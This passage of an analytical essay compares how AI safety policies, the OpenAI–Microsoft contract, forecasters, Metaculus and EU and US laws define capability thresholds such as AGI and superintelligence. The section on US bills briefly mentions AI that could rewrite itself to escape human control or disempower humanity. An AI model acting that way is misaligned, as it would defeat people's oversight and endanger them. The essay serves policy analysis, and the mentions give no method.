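Like Anthropic, Magic, a start-up building AI for programming, used a 50% trigger. In 2024 it said it would introduce a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities once a model scored above 50% on a public benchmark of general programming ability.

Outsiders can easily check a trigger like this, and a developer can apply it long before it builds more specialised tests. But a fixed score on a public benchmark soon loses its value as models improve or are trained on the test problems. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' policies and names Magic and xAI as unusual in relying heavily on numerical benchmarks.

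Google DeepMind uses *critical capability levels*, which describe the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. METR quotes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy, under which a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" in "reference scenarios". The scenarios serve as settings, but the definition doesn't require the model to help in any particular share of them.

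Expected harm weights each outcome by its probability and severity, which a count of passes does not. A 10% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 0.1% chance of 100,000 deaths both give 100 expected deaths. A model that adds a small risk in a terrible scenario could therefore matter as much as a model that adds a larger risk in a milder one. But estimating those probabilities is much harder than counting completed tasks.

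Google also has levels for the automation and acceleration of AI research. FutureSearch notes that the company's published information on Gemini 4 Argon lists both as "not reached". This doesn't necessarily mean that Google's research was less automated than Anthropic's, because each company uses its own wording, and Anthropic's November finding was partly about models it hadn't yet built.

### Numbers and judgement

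When Anthropic dropped the 50% trigger, SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI developers' risk management, objected that the company had replaced precise thresholds with vague descriptions. It argued that outsiders would have to trust Anthropic to interpret the descriptions, and that the company could change the standard as its models improved. Others replied that the old thresholds had never been precise. Only one had a percentage, and the tasks behind it were only examples.

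The reply is right that a percentage is only as precise as its list of tasks. Even so, the old trigger was easier to check, because anyone with the test results could count the tasks a model had passed. There is no similar way to measure how close a model is to replacing a research department. The first policy also required board approval and publication for any amendment, which could have alerted outsiders to a change in the list, but Anthropic changed the tasks without amending the policy.

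Anthropic argues that tests chosen in advance can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve each one. METR quotes a similar argument from Microsoft, which prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible.

Later progress supports part of this argument. In early 2026, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about twelve hours on software tasks. A model like that would very probably pass half of a set of two-to-eight-hour tasks, given ten tries at each. It would therefore have met the old trigger at a level of ability that Anthropic no longer thought required ASL-3 safeguards.

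Relying on judgement has problems too. After Anthropic's tests saturated, it relied heavily on a survey whose lowest answer allowed for almost a 50% chance. METR thinks the company may also have crossed its later threshold months before saying so. Even if everyone is honest, a developer that relies on its own judgement can be slow to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

Numbers can still be useful as alarms, even if they can't define the danger. A developer could publish several trigger scores before testing a model, and treat any model that reached one as dangerous until an independent reviewer agreed that it wasn't. This would allow for tests that turn out to be too easy, but the developer couldn't dismiss a result without the reviewer's agreement. Anthropic's first policy similarly called for a pause followed by an analysis, but the company would have done the analysis itself.

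The terms of an outside review can limit its independence. When METR reviewed the February 2026 report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it. For the November assessment, METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers couldn't see most of the evidence behind them.

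## Most and virtually all in AGI contracts, forecasts and laws

Contracts, forecasts and laws about advanced AI often use "most", "virtually all" or "a wide range" instead of a percentage. Whether such a word works depends on who interprets it, which tasks it covers and when the decision is due. In 2019, Microsoft and OpenAI made a commercial agreement depend on the word "most", and by 2026 they appear to have replaced the word with calendar dates.

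### OpenAI's charter and its contract with Microsoft

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI uses "AGI" to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" presumably means more than half, but the charter doesn't specify how to count work, for example by workers or by occupations. A quick learner could perhaps master the jobs held by half of all workers, since so many people work in shops, kitchens and warehouses, but nobody could master half of all occupations.

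In July 2019, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would invest in it and help sell some of its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft was buying only technology that fell short of AGI. The contract later became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

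The charter refers to "systems", but the contract refers to "a system". Suppose ten specialised systems each outperform people at a different 6% of all work. Together they cover 60%, which is arguably enough for the charter, but no single system outperforms people at "most" work, so the contract's definition isn't met.

#### The profit figure

A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a financial threshold, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report of these terms by The Information, a technology news site.

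Profit is easier to calculate than a share of all work, but it doesn't show how much work a system can do. A company could earn $100 billion in five years from one popular product that does very little of the world's work. Another company's system might outperform people at most jobs but earn almost nothing because competitors sell equally good ones. The reported wording also requires only the *ability* to generate the profits, so someone would have to judge a forecast of them. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

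The contract may have contained two thresholds. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes the profit condition as "sufficient AGI", a separate declaration that OpenAI could make. This would explain how the charter's wording and the profit figure could both apply. OpenAI executives also reportedly discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is far less than half of all economically valuable work, so the declaration would have been premature on any ordinary reading of "most". Some Microsoft executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable".

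#### The expert panel and the April 2026 amendment

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early. The companies then agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration. The table compares the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced that month with those that Microsoft announced in April 2026.

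| What the agreement covers | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive right to host access to OpenAI's models for software developers | until AGI | ended |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | until the panel verifies AGI | through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | not mentioned |
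| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | through 2032, even after AGI | through 2032, but no longer exclusive |

Under the October terms, the panel could reject a declaration of AGI, but nothing in the announcement allowed it to make one. The power to reject was a reasonable check, because OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early and ending its payments. But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies didn't disclose who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how it would define AGI. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said only that the contractual definition and process were unchanged.

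The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. It says OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause is gone. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Both are very probably right about the payments, but it is less clear what happened to the research rights. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, adds that the public documents don't show whether the panel still has any role or why the companies changed the terms.

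Whatever their reasons, the companies now have a payment rule that no one needs to interpret, because it depends on whether 2030 has ended.

### Forecasts of "virtually all" tasks

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones instead of a single date for AGI. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines one of them, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", as AI at least as good as top human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the group estimated a 35% to 65% chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

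The definition sets a demanding human standard and leaves out physical work, but it doesn't specify how much "virtually all" is. Suppose AI falls short of top experts on 20% of cognitive tasks in December 2026, and that this share halves every six months. AI would match the experts on 95% of tasks in December 2027 but on 99% only in February 2029. The milestone would therefore arrive just before 2028 if "virtually all" means 95%, but more than a year late if it means 99%.

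The AI Futures Project's second-quarter update defines another milestone, the "Automated Coder", without using shares. It is an AI that the leading AI company would keep for coding if it had to choose between the AI and its human software engineers. Todd describes the same milestone as full automation of the company's coding work.

The two descriptions can give different answers. Suppose a company produces 100 units of software a month with both engineers and AI, 40 with AI alone and 30 with engineers alone. It would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has an Automated Coder by the first description. But losing the engineers would reduce its output by 60 units a month, so the AI can't do all their work. It is easier to ask a company which it would rather lose than to ask it about every coding task, though the answer depends on how the company has organised itself around AI.

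Forecasters can disagree even when they share a definition. In early 2026, two of the group's authors gave median dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for the Automated Coder. The two-year gap came from how they weighed the evidence, so better wording would not have removed it.

Some forecasters set a date before they define what they are predicting. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" at that point, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. If OpenAI writes the definition after seeing the system, it can easily choose one that the system meets.

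#### Lists of tests on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus needs questions it can eventually settle, so its AGI questions replace "most tasks" with short lists of tests. The table summarises the rules for two of these questions and for a related question about the Turing test, in which an AI tries to pass as a person.

| Question | What the AI must do |
|---|---|
| Adversarial Turing test | hold up for at least two hours against judges who are experts in AI and are trying to expose it |
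| "Weakly general" AI | pass a text-only Turing test; score 90% on a test of ambiguous sentences; reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam; explore every room in the first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play |
| "General" AI | pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test; assemble a complicated model car; score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in a broad exam; solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems |

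Both AGI questions require a single system to pass every test. A chatbot that fools the expert judges for two hours but can't play *Montezuma's Revenge* would settle the Turing test question but not the "weakly general" one. A later version that passes all four "weakly general" tests but can't control a robot would not settle the other AGI question, because it couldn't assemble the car. A third system might beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and settle none of the three questions, because its developer trained it never to pretend to be human.

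Precise rules can also depend on details that few people care about. The "weakly general" question requires that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. A model with a perfect score could fail that condition if its training data included ten old exams from the internet.

The Turing test question also contains a joint threshold. An AI passes if at least 50% of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. If ten judges each compare the AI with five people, it passes when five judges each rate it above one person, even if the other five rate it below everyone. It would then have won only 5 of the 50 comparisons, or 10%.

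The order matters here too, because the same AI would fail if the rule required at least 20% of the participants to each be ranked below it by at least 50% of the judges. Only one judge in ten ranked it above any given person. Metaculus avoids the ambiguity with an example in which there are five human participants and the AI passes if at least half the judges pick a person as the most likely machine.

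The Metaculus question resolves as soon as a credible document reports that an AI has passed one well-designed test. Metaculus's administrators judge whether the test qualifies. The rules don't limit the number of tests, so an AI with a 5% chance of passing each one would have a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests.

### Legal definitions in the EU and the United States

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on developers of "general-purpose" AI models. To qualify as general-purpose, a model must display "significant generality" and be able to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The word "distinct" makes it harder to reach a wide range by splitting one task into many, but the Act doesn't say how many tasks are enough or how reliably a model must do them.

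In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines that use training compute as a stand-in for generality. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. These criteria are only indicative, and a speech-transcription model trained with more compute than that can fall outside the definition because it does only one narrow job.

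A developer can estimate compute before training begins but can't test a model on a wide range of tasks until after training. Regulators also don't have to agree on a list of tasks. But a compute threshold becomes outdated as better methods let models learn the same skills with less compute. Suppose a model takes 5 × 10²³ operations to train, and training becomes three times as efficient each year. Two years later, an equally capable model needs about 5.6 × 10²² operations and falls below the threshold. The Commission would then have to rely on the Act's wording or lower the threshold.

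The Act has a second tier for models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs there. A developer that disagrees has to argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

#### The proposed US ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and an AI need meet only one. The first covers AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

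The first definition is much less demanding than "superintelligence" suggests, because AI only has to match humans. The summary doesn't specify which humans. A model that outperforms a typical adult in law, medicine, mathematics, programming and translation has arguably already matched humans across a broad range of domains if "human" means a typical adult, but it may fall far short if "human" means the best specialist in each field. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) paraphrases the definition as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, which is stricter than the summary's wording.

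The definition also covers AI that people can "easily" modify to reach the required abilities. This deals sensibly with elicitation, because a developer couldn't escape the ban by releasing a model without the tools that bring out its full ability. But what counts as easy depends on who modifies the AI, and it changes as tools improve.

The bill also restricts systems with listed "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the bill's sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Even without the precursor traits, the wording of the first definition makes a similar objection plausible.

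Supporters could answer that a ban has to take effect before superintelligence exists, so it must cover some systems that fall short of it. They want to pause advanced AI development in any case. Sanders told Cappelletti that the aim was to "slow it down" and that the worry was AI that could act independently of human control. Someone who shares that worry would think it much worse to miss a dangerous model than to restrict a harmless one.

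This answer works better for the pause than for the ban. The bill would let developers resume work on advanced AI once a new federal department had set safety rules, but the ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The developer of an existing model could therefore have to wait for approval if the model counts as "advanced", or give it up if it counts as "superintelligent". Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, and US courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

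An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, uses similar wording. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, it would set up a programme to assess AI that could work on its own for long stretches, match or surpass human thinking "across most domains" and perhaps rewrite itself to escape human control. "Most domains" is a higher bar than "a broad range", and the other conditions narrow the group further. The bill's text on Congress.wiki requires a detailed recommendation for federal oversight within 360 days of enactment. Loose wording matters less here than in a criminal ban, because testing a borderline system unnecessarily wastes only some time and money.

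### Whether AGI has already arrived

In a June 2026 paper, Aguilera Briones examined why people disagree about whether the same AI systems are AGI. The paper rates types of definition as low, partial or high on five criteria, such as whether people could agree on the outcome of a test and whether the rule stays the same over time. It separately records who wrote each definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it and who can change it.

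Definitions based on performance, such as "better than humans at most cognitive tasks", scored worst, with "partial" on whether people could turn them into an agreed test and "low" on the other four criteria. Aguilera Briones faults them for leaving open which tests to use, how to combine the results and what counts as success. Anyone who claims that AGI has arrived can fill in these details after seeing what AI does well.

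Aguilera Briones then applied each approach to the typical claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The verdicts are based on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| What the definition measures | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on a chosen set of tasks | can pass, if people accept the tasks as broad enough |
| Share of economically valuable work | undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers |
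| Levels of performance and generality | not yet, since the systems are only "Emerging" |
| A full profile of human mental abilities | fails, mainly because of gaps such as long-term memory |
| Efficiency at learning unfamiliar tasks | fails, since the best 2025 competition entry solved 24% of puzzles that people find easy |

The claim and the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues both compare AI to a "well-educated adult". The definition requires AI to match that adult across ten domains, whereas the claim applies this demanding-sounding standard only to "many" tasks.

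Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the claim and assigned all the ratings, and acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other people would give the same ratings. The ratings therefore deserve limited weight, but the criticism of performance definitions doesn't depend on them, because any reader can see that "most cognitive tasks" comes with no list of tasks, aggregation rule or passing mark.

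Todd's article from early 2026 responds to people on the social network X who said that Claude Code and GPT-5.3 were already AGI. Todd disagreed because AI still had large gaps in its abilities. For example, it couldn't learn from experience over more than about a week, and it did worse than children at the video game *Pokémon*.

Todd also rejected the claim under OpenAI's economic definition, arguing that employers would have to prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. That is stricter than the charter, which requires only "most" work. The stricter reading probably didn't change the verdict in early 2026, when AI still failed at most freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but a system that could do 60% of all work would meet the charter's standard and not Todd's.

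Some people reply that the models already have enough raw intelligence and lack only the software to turn them into capable agents. Todd answers that some of the gaps look like missing skills. He adds that even if better software would fill them, nobody had built it yet, so AGI hadn't arrived. The two sides disagree here about whether to judge a model by what it does now or by what it could do with better software.

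The deeper disagreement is about whether an AI with gaps in its abilities can count as AGI. Suppose an AI beats skilled people at 70 of 100 cognitive tasks, roughly matches them at 20 and does worse than almost everyone at 10. One person could cite the 70 as evidence that AGI has arrived, while another cites the 10 as evidence that it hasn't. They may agree about all 100 results, so another success on the strong tasks won't settle their dispute. They need to decide whether any of the 10 are required for AGI. AI has improved considerably since Todd's article, so there are probably fewer gaps now, but people who disagree about whether gaps matter could keep disagreeing until none remain.

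Todd also has a practical reason for keeping the bar high. If people hear that AGI is already here and their lives have barely changed, they may conclude that it isn't very important, and so be unprepared for systems that can do almost everything a person can. This is a good reason to be careful about announcing AGI, but it isn't evidence about what current AI can do.

### The case for words and the case for numbers

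The best argument for vague wording is that nobody can foresee which tasks will matter. A 2019 contract with a fixed list of tests might have counted a system as AGI for abilities that now seem ordinary. A word such as "most" lets people apply the original purpose to new circumstances. People who can't agree on a percentage can also agree on a word, which is enough for a general discussion. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that vagueness is acceptable in a shared vocabulary but not in a formal verdict.

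Vague wording is also harder for developers to train for, because a company that could prepare a model for four named tests can't do the same for an unnamed selection from "a wide range of distinct tasks". This protects against gaming only if someone independent selects the tasks. A company that interprets the phrase itself can choose tasks its model already does well. OpenAI was in roughly that position with Microsoft until October 2025.

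A numerical threshold lets people know in advance whether they meet it and lets outsiders check the result. This is especially valuable when a mistake could send someone to prison or move billions of dollars. But the number may measure the wrong thing, as when profit is used to measure ability, or go out of date, as compute thresholds do. It can also look more objective than it is if someone with a stake in the result chose the list it is calculated from.

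The parties to a contract can renegotiate a bad definition, as Microsoft and OpenAI did. But Aguilera Briones points out that a country that adopts a definition written abroad may have no say when its authors revise it. Such a country needs experts who can test the definition locally and explain why a revision doesn't suit it, even if it lacks the resources to develop its own definition.

The EU's law describes the kind of model it is meant to cover, the guidelines supply a number that settles most cases, and the Commission can depart from that number when it produces an unreasonable result. A contract about AGI could treat "most economically valuable work" the same way. It could presume that a system qualifies once it outperforms skilled workers on tasks that account for 50% of the wages on a named list, and let an independent panel overrule the presumption if it publishes its reasons. The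 contract would also need a date on which the rights end if the panel never reaches a decision, like the 2030 limit that Microsoft and OpenAI put on the research rights in 2025.
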